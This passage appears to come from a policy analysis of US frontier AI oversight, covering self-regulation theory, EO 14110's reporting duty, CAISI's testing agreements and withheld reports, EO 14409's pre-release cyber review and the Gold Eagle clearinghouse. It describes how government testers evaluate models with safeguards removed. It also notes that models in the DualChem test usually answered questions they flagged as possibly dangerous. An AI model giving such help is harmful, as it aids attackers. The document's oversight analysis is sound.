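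### Why enforcement still matters

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to police their own compliance. They were more likely to keep that commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

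Short and Toffel's results complicate the idea of the shadow of hierarchy. A direct threat may persuade a firm to sign, but firms that sign under threat seem less likely to follow through. Regular inspection seems to improve performance more than threats do. Facilities with poor records were significantly less likely to keep their commitments, so self-policing was least effective at the facilities where regulators most needed it. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement".

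Frontier AI resembles the nuclear industry in having few companies, and the chemical industry in having strong competition and no regulator that can shut down a member. Like Responsible Care, the Accord prescribes management arrangements but does not set a safety level that models must reach. Its outside auditors improve on self-assessment. King and Lenox argue that effective oversight probably needs "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a firm and are independent enough to be honest about it. An auditor with access to a developer's systems would be informed, but it is less clear whether an auditor that the developer hires and pays counts as an outsider.

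Federal law also requires nothing from AI developers like the emissions reports that made King and Lenox's study possible. A researcher comparing the Accord's signatories with other developers would have to rely, as Wang and colleagues did, on what the companies chose to publish.

### Does the rule fit AI?

Congress had passed no comprehensive law and the administration preferred cooperation to regulation, so p0 looked low. In that case, the rule predicts that companies will make promises that cost them little. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. Wang and colleagues scored companies higher on marking AI-made images and audio than on protecting model weights, which is probably more expensive and certainly harder to show to customers.

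But the calculation also depends on how much a mandate would cost. A mandatory review that delayed a new model by several months could cost a frontier developer far more than the paperwork, because customers might move to a rival. If K were 1,000 instead of 100, cutting the probability of a mandate from 5% to 3% would be worth 20. The security incidents of 2026 probably raised p0 as well, and a bill with many of the Accord's ideas was already before Congress. Under those conditions, a developer could justify doing much more than signing the Accord to avoid a law.

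The weak point in this account is that the companies made their promises to a president who was not threatening to regulate them and who cannot stop Congress, a state legislature or his successor from doing so. If the companies wanted protection from a law, he could give them only part of it. They may have hoped that a visible pledge would make legislation seem less urgent to lawmakers, or they may simply have wanted good relations with an administration that buys their products.

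The record since January 2025 is also inconclusive. President Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order presumably lowered the threat of federal regulation, yet the 2023 commitments remained in place. A company motivated only by fear of a mandate should have lost interest in them, but it would have had no reason to announce this, since leaving an unmonitored pledge in place takes almost no effort.

Nobody can observe p0 or p1, so a determined supporter of the rule can make it fit almost any outcome. A fairer test would track developers' spending on safeguards over time. If spending rises when a bill advances and falls when the bill stalls, with no change in the models' capabilities, that would be good evidence of pre-emption.

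### Other motives, and why some developers want a law

Firms have many reasons to regulate themselves besides the fear of a mandate. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Firms in such industries partly share a reputation. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. An AI developer may similarly suffer from a rival's accident.

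Innes and Sam (2008) list several other possible motives for cutting pollution voluntarily, including avoiding future liability, deterring boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A company in court can also cite an industry programme as evidence that it followed accepted practice. AI developers have business customers who want assurance before they trust a model with their data, and employees who may leave if they think their employer is reckless. Some executives also believe their products could be dangerous, and would pay for safeguards even if there were no chance of a mandate.

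If these benefits are worth b in total, the programme is worthwhile when c is less than b + (p0 − p1) × K. With b at 10, firms facing an unlikely mandate would spend up to 12 instead of 2, so a costly voluntary programme doesn't prove that firms fear regulation.

The same reasoning helps explain why some frontier developers have asked for binding rules. A law ends free-riding because competitors can't opt out. It may also cost the developer very little. If a company already spends 15 on controls and a law requires everyone to do the same, its extra cost is close to zero, while a rival that has done nothing must spend the full 15. Innes and Sam also mention this motive, noting that voluntary action can lead to tighter standards that raise rivals' costs.

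A developer may ask for regulation out of concern for safety, self-interest, or both. The details of its proposal are better evidence of its motives than the request itself. A developer that supports duties it does not yet meet is accepting a burden, but if it supports rules that match its current practice, it may only be asking the government to burden its competitors.

### The case for letting standards mature first

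Supporters of voluntary schemes can reply that a weak programme may be an early version of a good one. Legislators who act before anyone knows how to test for a danger may write a poor test into law, and repealing it could take years. By contrast, the White House changed the scope of the 2023 commitments for the second group of signatories within two months, which would have been much harder with a statute. The Accord's suggestion that its steps might later become law fits this view.

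Responsible Care gives the argument some support. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative as saying that by October 2002 the industry had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He adds that successful programmes usually have a forum where members can negotiate new rules, as well as impartial checks and pressure from government or campaigners.

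The Accord has such a forum, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards. But the chemical industry took 13 years to reach its 2002 reforms, and independent researchers needed the emissions data that factories had to publish to show that the original programme was failing. If AI auditors report only to the boards that hire them, companies may learn which controls work while legislators learn very little. The argument for waiting to legislate is therefore much stronger when companies publish their test methods, failures and audit results, so that legislators can use them in a later law.

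## Testing agreements that outlasted a revoked order

The government can test frontier models itself, so legislators can learn about them without waiting for companies to publish. CAISI, a small body in the Commerce Department, has tested models since 2024 under voluntary agreements with developers. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but his officials kept the institute and have signed up more developers than Biden's did.

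### The reporting duty in EO 14110

Most of EO 14110 gave instructions to federal agencies, but one part reached private companies. Section 4.2, which appears in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), told the commerce secretary to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that might make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, enable powerful cyber attacks or escape human control. A company had to report:

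- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how it protected those;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power.

Until officials wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. A computing cluster was covered if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. Training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed, and at 40% it would take about a month.

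A computing threshold is easy to apply because a company can estimate the operations before training starts, whereas it can only measure a model's abilities afterwards. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, since a developer with more efficient methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold, and a model above it might be harmless.

The Mercatus Center, a think tank critical of the order, notes that Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The law made the requirements legally binding, unlike the 2023 commitments. But the order did not let officials stop a release, even if a company reported alarming test results.

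In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required the reports every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Biden left office.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in 2024

Just after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The order directed NIST to write testing guidelines but did not mention the institute.

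On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after their public release. Each company and the institute would also research how to measure capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

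*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. The institute therefore could not force a company to hand over a model or delay a release. If it found a serious problem, it could tell the company, which would decide what to do.

NIST did not say in its announcement when access would begin, or whether a company could object to the publication of results. The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports on them in November and December 2024. Both reports covered biology, cyber attacks and software development.

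The agreements gave the institute's staff access to the models, so they could design their own tests and notice what a company had missed. Under the reporting duty, a company described its own tests, so officials would learn only what the company had thought to try. But the duty covered every developer above the threshold, including those that would never have volunteered.

### What fell in January 2025 and what survived

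President Trump revoked EO 14110 through a broader order, EO 14148, that cancelled many of Biden's actions at once. The revocation had very different effects on the arrangements that had grown up around the order:

| Arrangement | What it rested on | After 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | EO 14110, using the Defense Production Act | Ended |
| Draft rule on quarterly reports | The same instruction | Unfinished, with no order behind it |
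| AI Safety Institute | A Commerce Department decision | Continued, with a new name from June 2025 |
| Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | The consent of both sides | Continued, and later renegotiated |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Each company's own decision | Continued, with changes by the companies |

The voluntary testing agreements continued after the order was revoked because they did not depend on the president's instruction. The binding duty to report did, so it ended at once. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a later president could order similar reports again.

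Officials had reason to reconsider the agreements but left them in place. Three days after the revocation, President Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under EO 14110 and told officials to suspend or undo whatever conflicted with his new policy. NIST had presented the agreements as building on Biden's order and on the 2023 commitments, which made them an obvious target. In February 2025 the institute also announced a new research partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

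Some tasks in President Trump's EO 14409 of June 2026 are similar to those in the revoked EO 14110, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Did companies change their promises?

Several companies changed their published commitments within three months of the revocation. Anthropic removed a list of its 2023 commitments from its website in February 2025, and the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed. Anthropic replied that it still stood by the commitments and would add a section showing how its work matched them.

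Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

The timing does not show that the revocation caused these changes. Google's pledge predated all of Biden's AI policies, and both Google and OpenAI faced competition regardless of who was president. Anthropic's case is closest to a direct reaction, but the company said that its promises had not changed. The three cases are consistent with companies keeping their safety plans but feeling free to loosen parts of them. They had the same freedom under Biden because his order never required them to keep a framework.

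### A new name and a narrower mandate

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk reported. The institute's standards were voluntary and had never legally limited anyone.

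CAISI stayed within NIST and became the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, according to NIST (2025). Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would also look for harmful foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems and represent American interests against burdensome regulation abroad.

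The AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy, confirmed this role. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers, and that NIST add AI to existing guidance on responding to security incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* links the second recommendation to the ten voluntary practices of October 2026, which CAISI wrote with two other federal bodies.

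People disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group, said the institute's core mission continued under a new name thanks to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. Carvao (2025) saw a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

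MacKenzie was right about the testing, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon is much the same under either name. Carvao's argument looks stronger for the institute's other work, since Lutnick's examples did not include bias or other harms to society. Carvao's worry about public accountability also proved reasonable a year later.

### The agreements of May 2026

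On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says these build on earlier partnerships, which the parties had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identifies the earlier partnerships as those with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI therefore had agreements with five leading American developers, but not with Meta, another company at or near the frontier.

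The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release, test them again afterwards and carry out other research. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced, still-unreleased models. If the count began with the agreements of August 2024, it averages about two a month.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. A normal model might refuse to explain how to attack a power station, so a tester would learn that its refusals work but not whether it could give a correct explanation. With the safeguards removed, the tester can measure how much help an attacker would get from the model by bypassing them or stealing the model weights. Testing both versions shows how much of the model's safety comes from the safeguards. Outsiders using the public version can't make this comparison,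 so these models are among the most valuable things companies give CAISI.

Experts from other agencies can take part in the evaluations. They regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which Biden's officials created in November 2024 and CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where an expert on nuclear weapons, for example, could check whether a model's answers come close to secret information. An ordinary company employee or a private auditor could not do this.

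NIST describes the purposes of the testing agreements as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition, and it does not list approving new models among them.

### The end of public test reports

The announcement was soon taken down. White House officials told CAISI to remove it, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. NIST had already emailed the text to its subscribers, so removing the page did not make the agreements secret. Nothing suggests that officials cancelled the agreements.

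In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out EO 14409. The Hindustan Times also reported that CAISI continued to evaluate models internally, and that some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain influence over testing. The White House replied that its agencies were working closely together.

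The instruction was supposed to last only while officials implemented the order. They declared the order's testing framework final on 3 August, but CAISI was still not publishing its assessments in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Congress had been asking for an explanation since August.

CAISI still does some public work. It helped to write the incident practices in October. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that CAISI was seeking public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra help that a model gives a user. CAISI also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. FedScoop reports that Scale AI tested roughly 30 frontier models on the questions. The models were generally about 50% accurate,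 and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even the questions they identified as possibly dangerous.

CAISI thus still tells the public how to test models, but it no longer says how particular models performed. The public also does not know:

- which models the 40 or more evaluations covered, and what they found;
- what changed in the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when the two sides renegotiated them;
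- how long before a release a company must provide its model, if there is any fixed period;
- whether a company can object to publication, or has ever changed or delayed a model because of CAISI's findings.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A report that describes exactly how a model broke into a computer system could help criminals do the same, and companies might share less if every weakness became public. Test questions also lose their value once they circulate, because developers may train models on them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI gave this as a reason for keeping DualChem's questions private.

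But none of these reasons requires officials to withhold everything. CAISI could publish the model's name, the areas it tested and a general result several weeks after the release, once the company has had time to fix the worst problems. The joint reports of 2024 show that a government tester can publish useful results without revealing its methods. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* that officials should explain such important decisions in public.

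The testing agreements remained in place after a presidential order was revoked, but an instruction from a few officials was enough to end public reporting. Neither CAISI nor the companies that had signed the agreements could prevent this.

### Why both sides continue

A developer gives up little by signing. It keeps the final decision on release and can presumably leave a non-binding agreement whenever it likes. In return, government experts, some with access to classified knowledge, test its models. A problem found before release also does the developer far less harm than an accident afterwards. And once five large developers have signed, customers and officials may suspect that a company that refuses is hiding something.

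Developers may also prefer CAISI to the alternatives. In June 2026, OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and it talked with the administration about preserving CAISI's power. According to analysts in the Hindustan Times article, companies might worry that national security officials would judge their models risky and delay their release. A civilian tester that knows the companies well and cannot block a release is much less threatening. Pre-emptive self-regulation follows the same reasoning. But this doesn't rule out a sincere interest in better testing, and OpenAI would not have needed to lobby for CAISI if it only wanted to avoid scrutiny.

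The agreements give the government access it would struggle to get otherwise. Officials can test a public model without asking anyone, as they can with foreign models whose weights are free to download, but they need the developer's help to test an American model before its release with its safeguards removed. Without a statute requiring this help, an administration that cancelled the agreements would know less about the models and gain nothing. The agreements also suit an administration that opposes regulation, because it can say it is watching the risks without imposing a rule.

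The bargain is weak because either side can ignore the test results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the Commerce Department's 2026 restrictions on exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities. But the evaluations apparently had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The article also says CAISI was only marginally involved when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

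The Accord of September 2026 makes CAISI's position harder to define. In the La Nación article, Logan Koepke of the technology nonprofit Upturn asks what role government testing plays if companies hire their own auditors. One answer is that CAISI doesn't depend on a developer's fees and can bring in experts with security clearances. It could also check the private auditors' work, for example by testing the same model and comparing the results, but nobody in the administration has publicly given it that job.

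### What CAISI can afford and what it can enforce

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year. CAISI also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology, which brings its 2026 funding to about $15 million, according to Transformer. The loan helps, but it is a poor basis for long-term hiring.

The centre's staff is small but well regarded. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But the centre has lost people, and it has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months.

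Testing is also becoming harder because companies increasingly sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of one that books a flight. A tester who looks only at the booking may miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way. To find it, the tester has to examine every step, which takes more time than marking a list of answers. According to La Nación, there is still no standard way of doing this.

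More money would not give CAISI more authority. No statute sets out its duties, and neither AI companies nor other agencies are legally required to listen to it. The commerce secretary could change its name and mission with a statement, and the White House could stop its reports without consulting Congress.

CAISI's place in the government is also uncertain. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think that being closer to the president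 could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since testers who work near the president may get his attention more easily but also feel more pressure not to publish findings he dislikes.

Two bills, both described by Transformer, would give CAISI a firmer basis:

- The **AI Security and Innovation Act** would write its existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a House budget ceiling allowed. It would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and have more powers.
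- The **Great American AI Act**, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move CAISI out of NIST. CAISI would license and oversee private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one, but would not have to follow its recommendations.

The first bill would make CAISI harder to abolish and could help it recruit. It would not necessarily bring back the public reports, because a requirement to test models does not include a duty to publish the findings unless Congress adds one. The second bill would change much more, but had little chance of passing in the 2025–26 Congress. Most Democrats objected to its provision on displacing state laws.

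Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to another department, such as Energy, State or War. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which may conflict with finding faults in a successful industry's products. But moving CAISI to a security department would probably make its results even more secret.

### The British institute

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, four months before the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. The British institute also has no direct regulatory powers, and it tests unreleased models with developers' permission.

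Britain spends much more on the work. Transformer says that Britain's institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while ABC News puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of Britain's. The ratios differ because the first uses CAISI's $15 million and the second its regular $10 million, but both suggest a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

The British institute also seems to have more effect than CAISI. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute discovered, but none that CAISI did. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its findings inform British regulation. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser.

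This comparison may be unfair to CAISI. Some of its best findings could be classified, or a company might have agreed not to mention them. Transformer also favours a stronger CAISI and is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, which takes an interest in AI policy. Still, developers had good reason to advertise that the American government had tested their models and helped to fix them, so if CAISI's work had led to many improvements, they would probably have mentioned at least a few.

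The British case suggests that a tester can be useful without a statute if it has enough money, skilled staff and colleagues in government who want its advice. CAISI may therefore lack more than legal powers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI would like CAISI to be able to do what the British body does, since the leading developers are American.

A well-funded institute in London can't fully replace one in Washington, though. The London institute depends on foreign companies for access to their models and could lose that access if they or the American government objected. It can warn OpenAI about a dangerous model, but only American officials can use export controls to restrict the model's sale abroad, as they did with Mythos and Fable.

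## The order on pre-release review that was cancelled and then signed

Under CAISI's testing agreements, developers decide whether to release their models. In April 2026 Anthropic chose a limited release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that Claude Mythos Preview would go only to selected partners, who could strengthen their cyber defences before the technology became more widely available. The model could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems without human help. About 50 organisations received it and began using it to repair their own software.

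No law required Anthropic to stage the model's release. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared hackers could use the model to launch devastating attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. But a staged release only works if the right organisations get the model early, and Anthropic had chosen the recipients itself. When it planned to add another 70, the White House opposed the plan, partly for national security reasons.

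Officials were soon discussing their own rules. Around the end of April, the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings on Mythos and similar models, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups, according to two unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The office was also considering a plan for the Pentagon to test the models that federal, state and local governments use.

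A draft order existed by 8 May. It would bring AI companies into existing programmes for sharing information about cyber threats but would not require government approval of new models, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). In *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns*, Mitchell (2026) wrote on 20 May that the draft put off deciding what to do if a model did badly in the review.

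### The cancelled ceremony of 21 May

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign the order in the Oval Office the next afternoon. *AI Governance by Phone Call*, by the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), recounts that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

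The president told reporters that he postponed the signing because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He also praised the jobs that AI was creating and said the order "could have been a blocker", according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

The behind-the-scenes accounts are less certain because they come from anonymous sources. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, who had left as White House AI czar in March, all spoke to the president between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Decoder, drawing on the *Washington Post* and Politico, reported that they warned him the review system could slow AI development.

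Politico reported the fullest version of Sacks's objection, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* summarises. He reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating with the government, that a federal review could slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become mandatory. Politico dates this conversation to Wednesday night, while Fortune reports a call on Thursday. These may have been separate conversations.

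News reports also gave other explanations. One of Axios's sources said the president "just hates regulation" and dismissed the order as something "doomers" wanted, a mocking name for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Some of Nextgov's sources said several chief executives could not attend. Semafor reported that the callers had found allies at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

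Both explanations could be true, since the president could have postponed the ceremony because he disliked the text and because the event would have been awkward. His remark about China closely matches Sacks's reported argument, so the calls probably mattered. But they may not have changed his mind, since he may already have disliked the order.

The industry was divided. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured voluntary vetting. Both already gave CAISI their models, so a review would have changed less for them than for Meta, which had no such agreement. But this can't be the whole explanation for the division, because Musk's xAI had also signed with CAISI.

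The president's supporters were also divided. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to require tests of advanced models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. On 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony, the president signed the order "quietly" (The Washington Times, 2026).

### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of EO 14409 covers frontier models. Clause (a) directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified benchmark, or standard set of tasks, and to set the threshold for a covered frontier model. For example, testers might give every model the same hundred computer systems and count how many it breaks into without help. The threshold would then be a score. The real tasks and score are secret, but TechTarget expected the review to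 focus on models that, like Mythos, can find and exploit flaws on their own.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside section 3.

The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. The order gives nobody else that job, and the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reads it as giving the director the final say. The wording is slightly ambiguous, though, because "such a determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it might not cover decisions on individual models. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see them.

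Clause (b) lets a developer ask about a model that is still under development, possibly months before launch. The framework must also set conditions for the government's access, which can last up to 30 days. These conditions must cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk, such as a government employee copying the model.

The order counts these 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected hospitals and banks on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. The government could have it from about 1 September, three months before the public. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order doesn't limit how long the partner stage that follows can last.

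The developer and the government choose the partners together. This is the biggest change from the Mythos release, in which Anthropic picked the recipients. The order has no rule for who decides if they disagree. Early access is valuable because a bank that receives a model a month before its rival can find and fix flaws in its own systems first. Section 2 separately directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

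Clause (c), which disclaims mandatory licensing, applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Officials therefore can't use the framework as a legal basis for licensing, but they can still restrict a model under a different law, as they did later in June when they suspended Anthropic's newest models.

Before the signing, Mitchell asked what would happen if government testers thought a model was too dangerous to release. None of the order's clauses covers this. The testers can tell the developer, but section 3 gives them no power to stop the release.

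### What changed between the draft and the order

Gizmodo published the whole of the leaked May draft, so anyone can compare it with the signed text.

| Provision | Leaked draft, May 2026 | Signed order, 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's role | Agencies consult the director of NIST | Agencies consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
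| Deadline for the benchmark and framework | 60 days | 60 days |
| Deadline for the cybersecurity clearinghouse | 30 days | 30 days |
| Who makes the determination on covered models | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Developer and government together |
| Clause disclaiming licensing | Included | Included, in the same words |

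Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts nearly identical. The shorter window is a real concession, although some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The other change gives the commerce secretary a formal say in a process that security agencies lead. Neither version mentions CAISI, the part of the Commerce Department that already tests these models.

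The draft already had the licensing clause, so the clause was not a concession. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) concluded that the core design had not changed. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war".

The day after the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Bessent at a hearing that the order was a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent answered that the only change was to cut the clearinghouse deadline from 90 days to 30 (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026).

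The leaked draft contradicts Bessent's account. It already gave officials 30 days to form the clearinghouse, and it was the period of government access to models that fell from 90 days to 30. Warner recalled a text "stronger than strictly voluntary" on industry's role in cyber defence. The leaked draft was voluntary on this point too, so he may have seen an earlier version.

### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws

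Officials carried out the less disputed part of the order first. On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that section 2 required the Treasury to form by 2 July. It was already receiving reports of security flaws when it launched, according to the announcement in EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

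Suppose two companies' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use. Gold Eagle should spot the duplication, confirm that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is, and help get a fix to hospitals before attackers discover the flaw. This coordination matters more as models improve, because they may find flaws faster than engineers can fix them.

Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative can't order a company to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. It was also unclear how Gold Eagle would relate to existing federal programmes. Anthropic was likely to take part.

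The Treasury's leading role had puzzled people since May, when a technology industry source told Axios that it was unclear what expertise the department had in this area. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggest that the role may reflect Bessent's large influence on AI policy after Mythos. The Treasury's statements also point to an early focus on banks, according to The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

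However, a bank may hesitate to report its flaws. A cybersecurity lawyer warned in Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026) that reporting them could expose the bank to regulators or lawsuits. When Gold Eagle began, the main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A voluntary clearinghouse needs those protections more than a compulsory one, because a worried company can choose not to take part.

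Gold Eagle is separate from the model review in section 3. A company can report flaws to Gold Eagle without giving the government a model, and a developer can join the review without joining Gold Eagle.

### A finished framework that outsiders cannot read

Officials were still negotiating the review when Gold Eagle started work. In early July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report of talks on release standards. On 29 July, three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the system was truly voluntary were still open questions.

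On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to see. The official replied that officials were not going to "broadcast" everything unclassified. Three unnamed sources then told Axios that the White House had no plan to publish the framework and that only companies in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

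White House staff went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to unnamed sources in Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds Google to the list and reports that the White House announced no agreements afterwards. Forlini called the text the current draft and wrote that it was unclear whether it was final, despite the official's statement the day before.

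Axios's sources said the meetings also covered open-source models, but gave no details. Early review is especially important for models that anyone can download, because a developer that learns of a danger after release can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

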